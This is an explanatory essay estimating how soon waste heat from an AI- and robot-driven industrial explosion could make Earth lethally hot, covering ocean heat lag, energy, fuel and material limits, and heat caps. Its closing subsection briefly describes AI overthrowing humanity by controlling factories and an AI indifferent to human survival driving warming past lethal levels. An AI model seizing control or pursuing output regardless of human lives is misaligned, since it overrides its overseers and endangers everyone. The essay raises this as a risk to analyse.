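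Robot production could grow much faster than electricity generation. Binder expects robot production to go from near zero to tens of millions within a few years, while electricity generation in his model takes six years to double twice. Manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far, so making 50 million would take at least nine doublings. At a kilowatt each, 50 million robots would use 0.05 TW, roughly as much as today's data centres (own arithmetic).

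A fast-growing sector raises the world total noticeably only when it is no longer small. Suppose it uses a share *s* of today's energy and everything else stays constant. It overtakes the rest after

$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)\ \text{doublings}$$

A sector with 1 percent of the total has to grow 99-fold, which takes 6.6 doublings. From then on, about ten doublings remain before heat stress, whatever the sector's original size (own arithmetic, from a world total of 20 TW):

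| What grows fast | Power now | Doublings to overtake the rest | Doublings to +12 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All energy use | 20 TW | – | 10.1 |
| A tenth of energy use | 2 TW | 3.2 | 13.4 |
| A hundredth of energy use | 0.2 TW | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Data centres | 0.055 TW | 8.5 | 18.6 |
| 100,000 robots | 0.0001 TW | 17.6 | 27.7 |

If energy use doubles every year, the number of doublings equals the number of years. Earth would reach heat stress after 10.1 years if all energy use doubled annually, and after 18.6 years if only data centres' use did. It would reach the boiling point after 13.4 years in the first case and 21.9 in the second. After five years of growth in data centres alone, they would use 1.8 TW, and the world total would have risen by only about 9 percent.

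The last row shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because robots couldn't multiply that far without mines, factories and power stations, which already use energy. The data-centre row has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

Nachtrieb and Smith make the mistake when they calculate that the boiling point is 67 years away. They apply 15 percent annual growth to the world's entire energy supply of 633 exajoules a year, or 20 TW. The 15 percent is the recent growth rate of data-centre electricity, which they put at only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. A simulation later in the paper has AI growing at 15 percent and everything else at 2 percent, but the 67-year figure comes from the simpler calculation.

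They also project that AI will use as much electricity as the rest of the world combined by about 2050. That looks several years too early. If other electricity use keeps growing at the 2.9 percent they give for recent years, AI's use would match it in the late 2050s. Electricity is less than a fifth of all energy use, so overtaking all other energy use would take longer. If AI's use grows at 15 percent a year and the rest at 2 percent, that would happen in about 2071 (own arithmetic, with continuous growth).

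Treating AI separately from other energy use puts both thresholds about four decades later. If all energy use grew from 20 TW at 15 percent a year, it would reach the heat stress threshold in 47 years and the boiling point in 62. Data centres, starting from 0.055 TW, would take 86 and 101 years (own arithmetic).

*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, calls the 67 years an upper bound because the Earth would become uninhabitable well before it reached 373 K. That would be right if all energy use grew by 15 percent a year. If only AI's energy use grows that fast, even reaching the heat stress limit would take more than 67 years.

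The blogger also objects that the paper's demand figure covers only running data centres, not the energy needed to build 15 percent more of them every year. But the 633 exajoules are the whole world's energy supply, which already includes construction. The objection applies better to a projection that starts from 0.055 TW, because that figure leaves out the energy used to make chips and buildings. Even if including it doubled the starting figure, that would remove only one doubling, or 4.6 years at 15 percent growth (own arithmetic).

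### A slow start

If the whole economy grows, the starting figure is 20 TW, but the first doublings would probably be slow. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes four years to double and two more years to double again.

If all energy use followed this schedule, it would reach 80 TW after six years. Another 8.1 doublings, at one a year, would bring it to the level for severe heat stress after 14 years in total, and to the boiling point after 17. The slow start delays both by four years compared with annual doubling from the beginning (own arithmetic).

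This may still be too fast, because the schedule is for electricity, which is less than a fifth of the world's energy use. If electricity doubled twice in six years and then once a year, while all other energy use stayed constant, heat stress would come after 16.5 years. The pace after the sixth year matters more. Binder's figure for an economy that reinvests half its output is a doubling every 20 months. If energy use grew at that pace after the sixth year, heat stress would come after about 19 years in total (own arithmetic).

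### Growth that speeds up

If growth accelerated, both thresholds would come sooner. Suppose the first doubling of energy use took one year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the middle of Forethought's range of one to five for robots. Nine doublings would then take five and a quarter years, and both thresholds would come within six years.

The results for different rates of acceleration are these (own arithmetic, from 20 TW):

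| Growth rate doubles after every | Years to +12 K | Years to 373 K | Doubling time on reaching +12 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10.1 | 13.4 | 1 year |
| 5 doublings | 7.5 | 8.4 | 3 months |
| 3 doublings | 5.4 | 5.7 | 6.5 weeks |
| 1 doubling | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9 hours |

The last row of the table is impossible because no power industry could double in nine hours. A commenter on Forethought's paper pointed out that the energy needed to make solar panels sets a minimum doubling time for factories that run on them. Even for the very light solar film in Binder's series, that minimum is about ten days.

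The middle rows depend much less on such extreme speeds. When heat stress arrives depends more on how soon growth speeds up than on how fast it eventually becomes. In the three-doubling case, the first three doublings take three of the 5.4 years before heat stress. If energy use could never double faster than once every three months, heat stress would come after 5.5 years. With a minimum doubling time of six months, it would come after 6.5 years (own arithmetic).

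A slow start therefore delays an accelerating economy too. The next table combines the cases, with acceleration after every three doublings (own arithmetic):

| Case | Years to +12 K | Years to 373 K |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating from 20 TW | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Two doublings in six years, then accelerating | 11.0 | 11.6 |
| Accelerating from data centres alone, minimum of three months | 7.6 | 8.5 |

The data-centre case looks surprisingly fast because it assumes that a small sector's growth can keep accelerating as the sector gets larger. By the time the sector used more energy than the rest of the world, its energy use would be doubling every three months, and it would have to keep that pace while building thousands of times more power supply than exists today.

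Power supply might also speed up much later than robot production. At the slow end of Forethought's range for energy industries, costs halve only after ten doublings. In that case, if energy use started out doubling every year, growth would not speed up until the planet reached 12 K of warming, so heat stress would still take about ten years, the same as with no acceleration (own arithmetic).

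## How far temperature lags behind power

The dates so far are when human power use would cross a threshold. The surface would reach the matching temperature later, because the sea must absorb a lot of heat to warm up. This delay adds a few years to a wait of three centuries if power use doubles every 30 years, but lengthens the wait by almost a third if it doubles every three months.

Earth's temperature already lags in this way. People have been adding greenhouse gases to the atmosphere for well over a century, and the planet still absorbs about 1 watt per square metre more than it radiates, according to satellite studies cited in *Analytical insights into the transient climate response* (Chtirkova, 2026). Most of that surplus is warming the ocean.

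### Adding heat storage to the energy balance

While the planet is still warming, it gains more heat than it loses, and the difference goes into storage:

$$C\,\frac{d\Delta T}{dt} = Q - \lambda\,\Delta T$$

Here Δ*T* is the warming in kelvins, *t* is time and *Q* is again the waste-heat flux. *C* is the heat capacity, the joules needed to warm an average square metre of the planet by one kelvin. The symbol *λ*, a growth rate in Binder's equations, now means the extra watts each square metre loses to space per kelvin of warming. Once the warming stops, the left side is zero and Δ*T* equals *Q*/*λ*, the equilibrium value.

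Now let *Q* grow exponentially, as *Q*₀e^(*gt*), where *g* is ln 2 divided by the doubling time. Suppose the warming grows at the same rate, as *A*e^(*gt*). Putting both into the equation and cancelling e^(*gt*) leaves *CgA* = *Q*₀ − *λA*, so *A* is *Q*₀/(*λ* + *Cg*) and

$$\Delta T = \frac{Q}{\lambda + Cg}$$

Warming that starts from zero is off this path at first, but comes within about 0.1 percent of it after ten doublings (own arithmetic). *Origin and Limits of Invariant Warming Patterns in Climate Models* (Giani, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) derives the same result for greenhouse warming.

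At equilibrium, a warming of Δ*T* takes a flux of *λ*Δ*T*. During exponential growth it takes (*λ* + *Cg*)Δ*T*, which is larger by a factor of 1 + *Cg*/*λ*. Power use must therefore go on doubling past the threshold:

$$\text{extra doublings} = \log_2\!\left(1+\frac{Cg}{\lambda}\right)$$

When growth is slow, the delay is about *C*/*λ* whatever the growth rate. When growth is so fast that *Cg* is much larger than *λ*, little of the heat escapes before the surface is hot. The temperature then depends on the total heat people have released, whereas the equilibrium temperature depends only on their present power use.

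### Values for the two constants

Warming a cubic metre of seawater by one kelvin takes about 4 million joules. Wind and waves stir the top of the ocean, so this mixed layer warms more or less as one body, while the water below warms more slowly. *C* therefore depends mostly on how deep the mixed layer is.

In *Transient climate response in a two-box energy-balance model. Part I*, Geoffroy, Saint-Martin and colleagues (2012) fitted a model with one upper layer and one deep layer to the warming that 12 large climate models simulated after carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled. On average, the upper layer took as much heat to warm as 81 metres of water over the ocean's share of the globe, or 2.4 × 10⁸ joules per square metre per kelvin.

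Simpler models use rounder figures. *The physics of climate change* (Jeevanjee, 2018) assumes a 100-metre mixed layer over the whole globe, which makes *C* about 4 × 10⁸. *EOS-ESTM* (2022), which describes a climate model for planets around other stars, mentions a 50-metre layer for the ocean's short-term response. The calculations below use 3 × 10⁸, equivalent to 75 metres of water over the whole Earth.

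Near 288 K, the simple formula for equilibrium temperature gives a *λ*, the extra heat lost for each kelvin of warming, of 4 × 238/288, or 3.3 watts per square metre. Large climate models, which include feedbacks, give 0.6 to 1.5, according to Chtirkova. A climate sensitivity of 3 K corresponds to a *λ* of 1.3.

### Corrected dates for lethal heat

With *C* at 3 × 10⁸ and *λ* at 3.3, *C*/*λ* is 2.9 years, and *Cg*/*λ* is 2.0 divided by the doubling time in years. If power use doubles every year, the factor 1 + *Cg*/*λ* is 3, and its base-2 logarithm is 1.6. If it doubles every three months, the factor is 9 and the logarithm is 3.2.

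The table adds these doublings to the 10.1 for severe heat stress. The last column repeats the calculation with *λ* at 1.3, starting from the 8.6 doublings that apply with feedbacks (own arithmetic throughout):

| Doubling time | Years until power crosses the +12 K threshold | Extra doublings | Years until the surface warms by 12 K | The same, with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30.5 years (2.3% a year) | 307 | 0.1 | 310 | 270 |
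| 2 years | 20 | 1.0 | 22 | 21 |
| 1 year | 10.1 | 1.6 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| 6 months | 5.0 | 2.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 3 months | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 month | 0.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With annual doubling, lethal heat comes after about 12 years instead of 10. With Shulman's one-month doubling time, it would come after nearly 15 months instead of 10. Faster growth allows more extra doublings before lethal heat, but each takes less time, so the delay shrinks from almost three years at historical growth to under five months with one-month doubling.

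The other projections shift similarly. If energy use doubled only twice in the first six years because of electricity's slow start, then doubled every year, warming would reach 12 K after just under 16 years instead of 14. If growth sped up after every three doublings, warming would reach 12 K after about 5.8 years instead of 5.4 (own arithmetic).

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when Earth would reach the boiling point from power use alone, and Balbi and Lingam also use an equilibrium model. Both leave out the time it takes to warm the ocean, which is reasonable at the growth rates they consider. Even at Nachtrieb and Smith's 15 percent a year, warming the upper ocean would add only two or three years to the 67 years they calculate (own arithmetic).

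These dates depend only moderately on the mixed layer's depth. With annual doubling, warming would reach 12 K after 11 years for a 50-metre layer confined to the ocean, and after 12 years for Jeevanjee's 100-metre layer over the whole globe. With doubling every three months, it would take 3.1 to 3.4 years (own arithmetic).

Because of the delay, the surface temperature would also understate the danger. If power use doubled every year, the surface would be only 4 K warmer than today when power reached the level that would eventually warm it by 12 K. If power use doubled every three months, the surface would be 1.3 K warmer at that point. People could still avoid the other 8 to 11 degrees by cutting their power use quickly, but holding it constant would not be enough, since half of the remaining warming would occur in about two years.

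Waiting until the surface had warmed by 12 K would be worse, because with annual doubling people would by then be using about three times the threshold power. If they held it there, the surface would eventually warm by more than 30 K (own arithmetic, using the simple equilibrium formula).

### Why feedbacks matter less when growth is fast

Feedbacks change *λ*, the extra heat that escapes to space per kelvin of warming, but they don't change the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of water. At historical growth, *Cg*, the heat that goes into the water per kelvin of warming, is only 0.2 watts per square metre per kelvin, so *λ* almost alone determines the warming. The two terms are equal at a doubling time of two years, when half of the waste heat escapes to space. At a doubling time of one year, *Cg* is 6.6, twice *λ*. At three months it is 26, and only about a ninth of the heat escapes (own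 arithmetic).

This is why the last two columns of the table converge. Under annual doubling, a climate sensitivity of 3 K brings lethal heat 17 months closer on the power threshold alone, but only about five months closer after the correction for the ocean. With doubling every three months, the correction reduces the difference from four months to less than three weeks.

Another uncertainty about *λ* also becomes less important. The IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, reports that the strength of the feedbacks depends on which parts of the ocean warm most. In all six models it compares, Earth sheds less heat per degree of warming after carbon dioxide quadruples than it did over the historical period. The average difference is 0.6 watts per square metre per degree. That is a large change over centuries, but with annual doubling it would move the date by little more than a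 month (own arithmetic).

### Land warms before the sea

The correction applies to an average dominated by the ocean, but people live on land, which warms much sooner. Soil and rock conduct heat poorly, so only a thin layer warms quickly, and the whole atmosphere stores only about as much heat per degree as a layer of water two and a half metres deep.

A three-region model in Giani and colleagues' paper shows how large the difference could be. It divides the planet into equal thirds with the heat capacities and feedbacks typical of land, low-latitude ocean and high-latitude ocean. The response time is *C*/*λ* for each region. The last two columns apply the formula above to an evenly spread waste-heat flux (own arithmetic):

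| Region | Equivalent depth of water | Response time | Years to +12 K, doubling yearly | Years to +12 K, doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 10 m | 1.5 years | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| Low-latitude ocean | 150 m | 9.5 years | 12.2 | 3.5 |
| High-latitude ocean | 1,500 m | 280 years | 15.3 | 4.3 |

On these figures, the land warms by 12 K at about the time the uncorrected calculation gives, or a little earlier. It can happen earlier because the model includes feedbacks that the 10.1-doubling figure leaves out.

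This contrast between land and sea is too sharp because the regions in this version of the model exchange no heat. In reality, winds would carry much of the land's extra heat out to sea, delaying warming on land and speeding it up over the water. But people release most of their waste heat on land, which covers less than a third of the planet, so land would receive more heat per unit of area than the sea.

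Humidity also affects the comparison. Most of the moisture in the air comes from the sea, so if the sea stayed fairly cool, the land would be hotter but drier than on a planet that had warmed by 12 K everywhere. The wet-bulb temperature would probably rise less than the air temperature. The ocean might therefore delay lethal conditions on land somewhat, but the delay may not be the full 1.6 years.

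### Heat that leaks into deep water

A single layer with a fixed *C* also leaves out the water below it. Chtirkova explains that the ocean responds like a shallow reservoir when warming begins and like a deeper one as heat moves down. The apparent heat capacity therefore grows with time, so a value fitted to the upper ocean works better for fast growth in power than for slow growth.

A two-layer model gives the size of the error. *Recent global temperature surge amplified by record-low planetary albedo* (2024) uses a heat flow from the upper layer to the deep one of 0.74 watts per square metre per degree of difference between them. If power doubles every year, this flow delays 12 K of warming by about five weeks. At 2.3 percent growth a year, it raises the total delay from 3 years to 9, or from 7 to 20 with feedbacks (own arithmetic). Even 20 years is small compared with a wait of more than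 250 years.

Chtirkova treats the ocean as a continuous column through which heat spreads by mixing. At the mixing rate she gives for the upper ocean, warming that doubles every year would fade to about a third of its surface value only some 34 metres below the mixed layer. In this model, heat leaking below the mixed layer delays warming by a little over three months, which is longer than in the two-layer model but still much shorter than the delay caused by the upper ocean (own arithmetic).

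### Heating the whole ocean to 100 °C

The linear equation becomes unreliable for much larger warming because it assumes that *λ*, the heat lost per degree, is constant. In the simple equilibrium formula, *λ* rises from 3.3 watts per square metre at 288 K to 7.2 at the boiling point. In a real atmosphere full of water vapour, it could fall almost to zero as the outgoing radiation approached its limit.

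A check that hardly depends on *λ* is to compare the heat needed to bring the entire ocean to 100 °C with all the heat people would have released. According to Chtirkova, the ocean would be about 2,600 metres deep if spread evenly over the globe. Its average temperature is about 4 °C, so it would have to warm by 96 K. That takes some 5 × 10²⁶ joules, or about 800,000 years of energy use at today's rate (own arithmetic).

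Nachtrieb and Smith give the formula for total energy use during exponential growth, which they need to calculate when fuels run out. With a starting power of *P*₀, it is

$$\text{total heat} = \frac{P_0}{g}\left(e^{gt}-1\right)$$

If power use starts at 20 TW and doubles every year, it crosses the threshold for boiling after 13.4 doublings. The total energy used reaches 5 × 10²⁶ joules, enough to heat the whole ocean to 100 °C, after 19.1 doublings, almost six years later. If power use doubles every three months instead, it would cross the threshold after 3.4 years, and the ocean would reach 100 °C after 5.3 years, or 21.1 doublings. Little heat would escape to space during such fast growth, so including it would barely change these figures (own arithmetic).

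The surface would heat up before the whole ocean did. Jeevanjee estimates that the deep water takes about 600 years to adjust, and Chtirkova's model gives nearly a thousand. Heating from above would slow the mixing of surface and deep water further, because warm water is lighter and floats on cold water.

If only the upper layer had to warm, the surface would reach 100 °C after about 14.6 years of annual doubling, roughly 1.2 doublings past the power threshold. By the time enough heat had built up to warm the whole ocean that much, people would be using about 11 million TW, or about 90 times the sunlight Earth absorbs (own arithmetic).

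## What could stop the growth before the threshold

Severe heat stress is 10.1 doublings away, at about 1,100 times today's energy use, and the boiling point is 13.4 doublings away, at about 11,000 times. If the energy came from solar panels, growth would stop after about eight doublings, when panels covered all the land. Known coal, oil and gas would also last about eight doublings if power use doubled every year. Going further would take reactors, panels on the sea or collectors in space, and people might decide to stop the growth before then.

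### How solar panels heat the planet

A solar panel heats the planet only by being darker than what it covers. Balbi and Lingam work out by how much. Sunlight brings an average of 340 watts to each square metre of the planet. Suppose panels cover a fraction *f* of the surface and reflect a share *A*ₛ of the light, while the rest of the planet reflects a share *A*, or 0.3. Per square metre of the whole Earth, the panels collect a power *P* and add an amount of heat *Q*:

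$$P = 340\,f\,(1-A_s), \qquad Q = 340\,f\,(A-A_s)$$

Dividing one by the other removes *f*:

$$Q = P\,\frac{A-A_s}{1-A_s}$$

A panel that reflects 10 percent adds 0.22 watts of heat for each watt it collects, compared with 0.3 for a perfectly black one (own arithmetic).

There is therefore a ceiling on how hot ground-based solar power could make the Earth. If perfectly black panels covered the whole planet, they would collect all 173,600 TW of sunlight, 13.1 doublings above today's energy use. The Earth would absorb 1/0.7 times as much sunlight as it does now, so its temperature in the simple model would be

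$$T = 288 \times \left(\frac{1}{0.7}\right)^{1/4} = 315\ \text{K}$$

That is an average of 42 °C, 27 K warmer than today, which is lethal but far below boiling. Reactors producing the same power would warm the Earth by more than 70 K (own arithmetic).

Solar panels on the ground couldn't warm the Earth by even 27 K in this model, because clouds and air reflect about three-quarters of the sunlight that Earth sends back to space. A black surface under today's clouds would absorb only about 23 more watts per square metre, enough for 7 K of warming. That would bring the total absorbed to about 261 watts (own arithmetic). If Earth instead absorbed all 340 watts, it would take in more than the roughly 300 that a very humid atmosphere can send to space, and the oceans would eventually boil away, whatever the simple formula gives.

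The formula also assumes perfectly efficient panels, so Balbi and Lingam call its result a lower bound. A real panel might turn a fifth of the light into electricity and the rest directly into heat. It then has to darken five times as much ground for the same electricity. The next table assumes panels that reflect 5 percent of the light and deliver 20 percent as electricity, with typical reflectivities for the surfaces (own arithmetic):

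| Source | Heat added per watt of electricity |
|---|---|
| Perfect black panels, planetary average | 0.3 W |
| Real panels on the sea (reflects 6%) | 0.05 W |
| Real panels on fields (reflect 20%) | 0.75 W |
| Real panels on bright desert (reflects 35%) | 1.5 W |
| Nuclear reactor | 3 W |

Solar power still adds the least heat, but in a desert it adds half as much as a reactor with the same output. The true heat figures for solar power on land are somewhat lower, because clouds and air already stop some of the light that the ground reflects.

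### Running out of land

Binder's series on the industrial explosion estimates that its thin plastic solar film would deliver about 6,000 TW if it covered all the world's land, which is 8.2 doublings above today's 20 TW. Murphy's older calculation starts from 20 percent efficient panels instead, also on all land, and implies a similar ceiling of about 6,700 TW. But electricity does more work than the same amount of energy in fuel, and 6,000 TW of electricity is 9.7 doublings above the 7 TW of useful energy that people get today (own arithmetic).

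If the land reflects about a quarter of its sunlight and solar film reflects only 5 percent, covering all the land with film would add roughly as much heat as the film delivered in electricity. The Earth would warm by about 3.5 K in the simple model, or 9 K at a climate sensitivity of 3 K (own arithmetic), both below the 12 K threshold for severe heat stress. But people would starve because the film would have replaced every field. Sparing the third of the land that people farm would lower the ceiling to about 4,000 TW, a loss of only 0.6 of a doubling.

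Adding film that floats on the oceans would raise the total to about 20,000 TW, or ten doublings. This would add little more heat, because the sea is already dark. But the film would have to survive storms, and it would block the light that marine life depends on.

Forethought sets its limit for robots slightly higher than Binder's land ceiling. It assumes they use 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth, about 10,000 TW, which would run 100 trillion robots at 100 watts each. That is 9.0 doublings of energy use. At the yield of Binder's film, however, collecting 10,000 TW would take panels covering half the planet (own arithmetic), so the 5 percent assumption is modest only if panels become much more efficient.

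### Running out of fuel

Every joule from fuel adds heat, so fuels could in principle push the Earth past the threshold if there are enough of them. According to Binder's series, known reserves of coal, oil and gas contain about a trillion tonnes of carbon, and all known resources contain 7.5 trillion or more. Reserves are deposits that companies can extract profitably today, while resources also include deposits that are too expensive to extract for now.

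At 20,000 TW, the reserves would last 23 days. The table gives the same figure for other fuels and the number of doublings each would allow if it supplied all the world's energy from now on (own arithmetic, from the usual estimates of uranium, lithium and deuterium):

| Fuel | Lasts at 20,000 TW | Doublings at 2.3% a year | Doublings at one a year | Doublings at one every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
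| Coal, oil and gas, reserves | 23 days | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Coal, oil and gas, known resources | 6 months | 3.6 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| Uranium on land, today's reactors | 2 days | 0.2 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Uranium on land, breeder reactors | 1 year | 4.6 | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| Lithium on land, for fusion | 4 years | 6.4 | 11.4 | 13.4 |
| Uranium in seawater, breeder reactors | 570 years | 13.7 | 18.6 | 20.6 |
| Deuterium in seawater, for fusion | 24 million years | 29 | 34 | 36 |

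Faster growth can reach a higher level of energy use on the same fuel supply because it burns less fuel along the way. If energy use doubles every year, an economy that has reached 20,000 TW has used only as much fuel as it would burn in about 17 months at 20,000 TW. If energy use doubles every 30 years, it has used about 44 years' worth. Fuel supply would therefore stop slow growth on fossil fuels very early, but it is a weak limit on an industrial explosion.

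Binder expects cheap oil to run out first, once the economy has grown severalfold (two or three doublings), while coal and gas could last much longer. He thinks the climate would limit their use before scarcity did. The IPCC's central estimate is about 1.65 K of warming for each trillion tonnes of carbon burned. Extrapolating that to 7.5 trillion tonnes, well beyond the range it comes from, gives 12 K from carbon dioxide alone (own arithmetic), which supports his view. Burning all fossil fuel would therefore make the Earth lethally hot through the greenhouse effect, even if waste heat stayed below the threshold.

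Today's reactors use less than 1 percent of the energy in natural uranium. Breeder reactors turn the rest into fuel as they run, but they need a stock of fissile material to start, roughly five tonnes for a large one. All the fissile uranium in known deposits on land would be enough to start about 11,500 large breeders, which together would give off 35 TW of heat. After that, the starting fuel for each new reactor would have to come from existing ones, and typical designs take ten years or more to breed enough to start another. At ten years per doubling, going from 35 TW to the heat-stress level would take about 90 years (own arithmetic).

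Uranium from seawater would avoid the wait, but supplying 20,000 TW would require filtering about 2.4 million cubic kilometres of water a year, even with perfect extraction. That is about 60 times the flow of all the world's rivers. Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, is far more plentiful in seawater, and the same power would require only about 55 cubic kilometres a year. Fusing deuterium alone is harder than fusing it with tritium, which reactors would make from lithium. No fusion plant of either kind supplies electricity yet.

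### How fast reactors could multiply

Reactors now release about 1 TW of heat, a twentieth of the world's energy use. If they had to supply the heat for 12 K of warming, their output would have to double 14.4 times, compared with 10.1 times for total energy use (own arithmetic).

The fastest growth on record came in the 1970s, when the world's nuclear capacity rose about eightfold, from some 17 to 135 gigawatts. Capacity doubled every 3.3 years, though from a small base. At that pace, 14.4 doublings would take 48 years. If robots could build a reactor in three years and the capital produced 80 percent of its own value each year, the formula for construction delays gives a doubling time of 2.2 years, so 14.4 doublings would take 32 years. Building a reactor in six months would cut the total to about 17 years (own arithmetic).

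These times would be shorter if a large solar-powered economy came first, because an industry hundreds of times bigger than today's could start many thousands of reactors at once instead of multiplying a few hundred. But no known energy source combines the two conditions that produce the most alarming dates, doubling times of weeks and full heating from every watt. In Binder's analysis, solar film can double fastest, but it heats the planet least per watt and runs out of land after eight doublings. At his bound of 16 days per doubling, the film would cover all the land in four and a half months (own arithmetic).

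### Power and industry in space

Collectors in space could supply more energy than the sunlight that falls on Earth. But as Balbi and Lingam point out, they would add energy from outside Earth, so all the power they beamed down would heat the planet, as a reactor's does, while energy lost in space would not.

Delivering 21,500 TW this way would take about 79 million square kilometres of collectors, if a fifth of the light they caught reached the ground as power. If the collectors were as light as Binder's film, at 100 grams per square metre, they would weigh 8 billion tonnes. Rockets now lift a few thousand tonnes a year, so the annual tonnage would have to double about 21 times to lift all the collectors in one year (own arithmetic). Making them on the Moon would reduce the launches, but would also require building factories there.

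Industry operating in space adds almost no heat to the Earth. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times Earth's solar energy and cooling capacity, enough for another 31 doublings (own arithmetic). Computing is the easiest industry to move because its product is information. A data centre in orbit could design a drug and transmit the result to Earth, while the heat from the computation stayed in space.

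An article in The Space Review predicts that all further growth in heat output will take place off Earth well before waste heat matches sunlight. It also describes hypothetical fountains of molten salt that would radiate heat into the sky. The idea has some physical basis, because radiation rises steeply with temperature. A surface at 1,000 K could radiate 21,500 TW from an area the size of Japan (own arithmetic). But the air absorbs much of the infrared, so the radiators would have to stand very high. Heat is also hard to concentrate, because moving one joule of it from room temperature to 1,000 K takes at least 2.3 joules of work, which must then be radiated too.

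Another way to offset waste heat is to let in less sunlight. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the air, shades in space and moving the Earth to a wider orbit. Offsetting the waste heat released at the 12 K threshold would require blocking 18 percent of sunlight. Blocking half would allow 82,000 TW of human power before the Earth warmed by 12 K, which is 12.0 doublings instead of 10.1 (own arithmetic). Blocking that much would ruin harvests and add fewer than two doublings, or less than two years if energy use doubled annually.

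### Running out of materials

Binder's series also compares the metals in its solar power system, including batteries and transmission lines, with what geologists have found. The masses below come from the series, and the last two columns are own arithmetic:

| Material | Needed for 1,000 TW (million tonnes) | Known reserves (million tonnes) | Power at which reserves run out | Doublings from 20 TW |
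|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 3.1 | 0.19 at most | 60 TW | 1.6 |
| Iodine | 91 | 6.3 | 70 TW | 1.8 |
| Tin | 12 | 6.0 | 480 TW | 4.6 |
| Nickel | 259 | 140 | 540 TW | 4.8 |
| Copper | 884 | 980 | 1,100 TW | 5.8 |

Binder rounds these limits to about 100 TW for caesium and iodine and about 1,000 TW for tin. Seawater contains enough iodine for any of his cases, though at a higher price. More caesium is harder to find, but only the light-absorbing layer uses it, and he thinks other recipes should work without it.

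He expects copper to run short only after panels have covered most of the land, which looks optimistic on his own figures. Covering all the land would take 5,300 million tonnes of copper. Known resources, including deposits too poor to mine today, total 1,500 million tonnes, enough for about 1,700 TW. His claim holds only if miners also find and extract the roughly 3,500 million tonnes that the US Geological Survey estimates are still undiscovered. However, aluminium could replace copper in many cables, and his design already uses it for long-distance lines. Nickel runs short slightly sooner than copper and deserves as much attention.

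Reserves are a poor guide to a hard limit because they grow when prices rise or miners explore. Binder argues that mining is only about 1 percent of output in a fully automated economy, so even large cost increases would barely slow it. A tenfold rise in mining costs would bring mining's share to about a tenth of output. This argument is convincing for a single decline in ore quality but less so for a metal that becomes a hundred times harder to extract, though by then engineers would have strong reasons to design products without it.

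The supply of iron for steel could also limit reactor construction. A large reactor contains roughly 40,000 tonnes of steel. The world's iron reserves, about 87 billion tonnes of metal, would be enough for reactors with a combined heat output of 6,500 TW, or 8.3 doublings from today's energy use, and known resources would be enough for about 19,500 TW, or 9.9 doublings (own arithmetic). Iron makes up a twentieth of the Earth's crust, so this would hardly end growth, but it would force builders to use less steel per reactor or mine poorer ore just before the lethal threshold.

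### Deciding to stop

Balbi and Lingam see three ways for exponential growth on a planet to end: the species dies out, it stops or slows its growth, or it moves its energy use into space. They add that growth might cause a collapse short of extinction, after which people would use less energy and the planet would cool.

That brake works when people run the economy, because heat that kills workers and harvests also cuts production. It would be much weaker in an automated economy. The maximum efficiency of a heat engine is 1 − *T*c/*T*h, where *T*c is the temperature of its surroundings and *T*h that of its heat source. An engine running at 600 K could at best turn 52 percent of its heat into work today, 50 percent after 12 K of warming and 45 percent after 42 K (own arithmetic). Many chips already run hotter than 57 °C, which would be the average temperature after 42 K of warming. Machines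 would lose a few percent of their output at temperatures that killed nearly everyone. Their owners' reason to stop the growth is that they, their families and their customers also live on Earth.

Energy growth could stop in time without making anyone poor. At a climate sensitivity of 3 K, a worldwide cap that held warming from waste heat to 1 K would still allow about 660 TW, five doublings above today's use. That is 83 kilowatts each for eight billion people, nine times what an American uses now (own arithmetic). In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman suggests that if heat limits production on Earth, it becomes a global problem like climate change, and states could receive quotas based on population, past economic contribution or a mix of the two.

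#### Whether competition would break a cap

Binder doubts that restraint would last. If one American state banned the robots, builders would move to another. If the United States held back and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industry. Even if both agreed to hold back, they would have to stop every other country, and because the temptation would never fade, he concludes that "someone would say yes." Shulman makes a similar argument about building restrictions, suggesting that a country such as the United Arab Emirates might allow what others forbid and multiply its income a hundredfold.

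Both discuss bans on fast growth in general, and neither applies the argument to a cap on heat. The same temptation would exist under a heat cap, because a country would keep the profit from its extra energy use but share the harm with the rest of the world. A country that produced 1 percent of the heat at the 12 K threshold would have 215 TW, ten times what the whole world uses today, and by itself it would warm the planet by only about 0.1 K (own arithmetic).

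Heat is unusually hard to produce in a small country that serves as a haven from a heat cap. If the Emirates released 215 TW on their 84,000 square kilometres, every square metre would give off about 2,600 watts day and night, more than twice the strength of the midday sun (own arithmetic). The country would become unlivable long before the planet did. Cheating on that scale would take a very large territory or the open ocean, and satellites that measure infrared would detect it at once. A few large states could therefore police a heat cap more easily than a ban on robots or software, if they wanted to. Enforcement would be hardest at sea, because most of the ocean belongs to nobody.

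Time is a bigger problem. Shulman warns that governments need to start preparing to regulate AI years in advance, because treaties and ways of enforcing them take that long to develop. If power use doubles every year, it takes 3.7 years to go from a level that would eventually warm the Earth by 1 K to one that would eventually warm it by 12 K, and the ocean would delay much of that warming. States have occasionally moved that fast. They signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying gases two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, but that treaty covered a few chemicals with available substitutes, whereas limits on power use would restrict the main source of every country's military and economic power.

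A cap would be easier to accept if industry could move to space, because a company or state that obeyed the cap could keep growing there. But space industry would have to be ready by the time the cap started to limit growth on Earth. Balbi and Lingam leave open whether a species could expand into space before growth on its home planet destroyed it. Based on the launch figures above, the timing would be close for an economy that doubled every year.

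#### If machines made the decision

All of this assumes people are still in charge. Forethought warns that a faster industrial explosion could let AI overthrow humanity sooner, since many ways of doing so depend on controlling new factories and machines. An AI that wanted more output and didn't care whether people survived would have little reason to stop at 12 K of warming, because its machines would work almost as well after 42 K.

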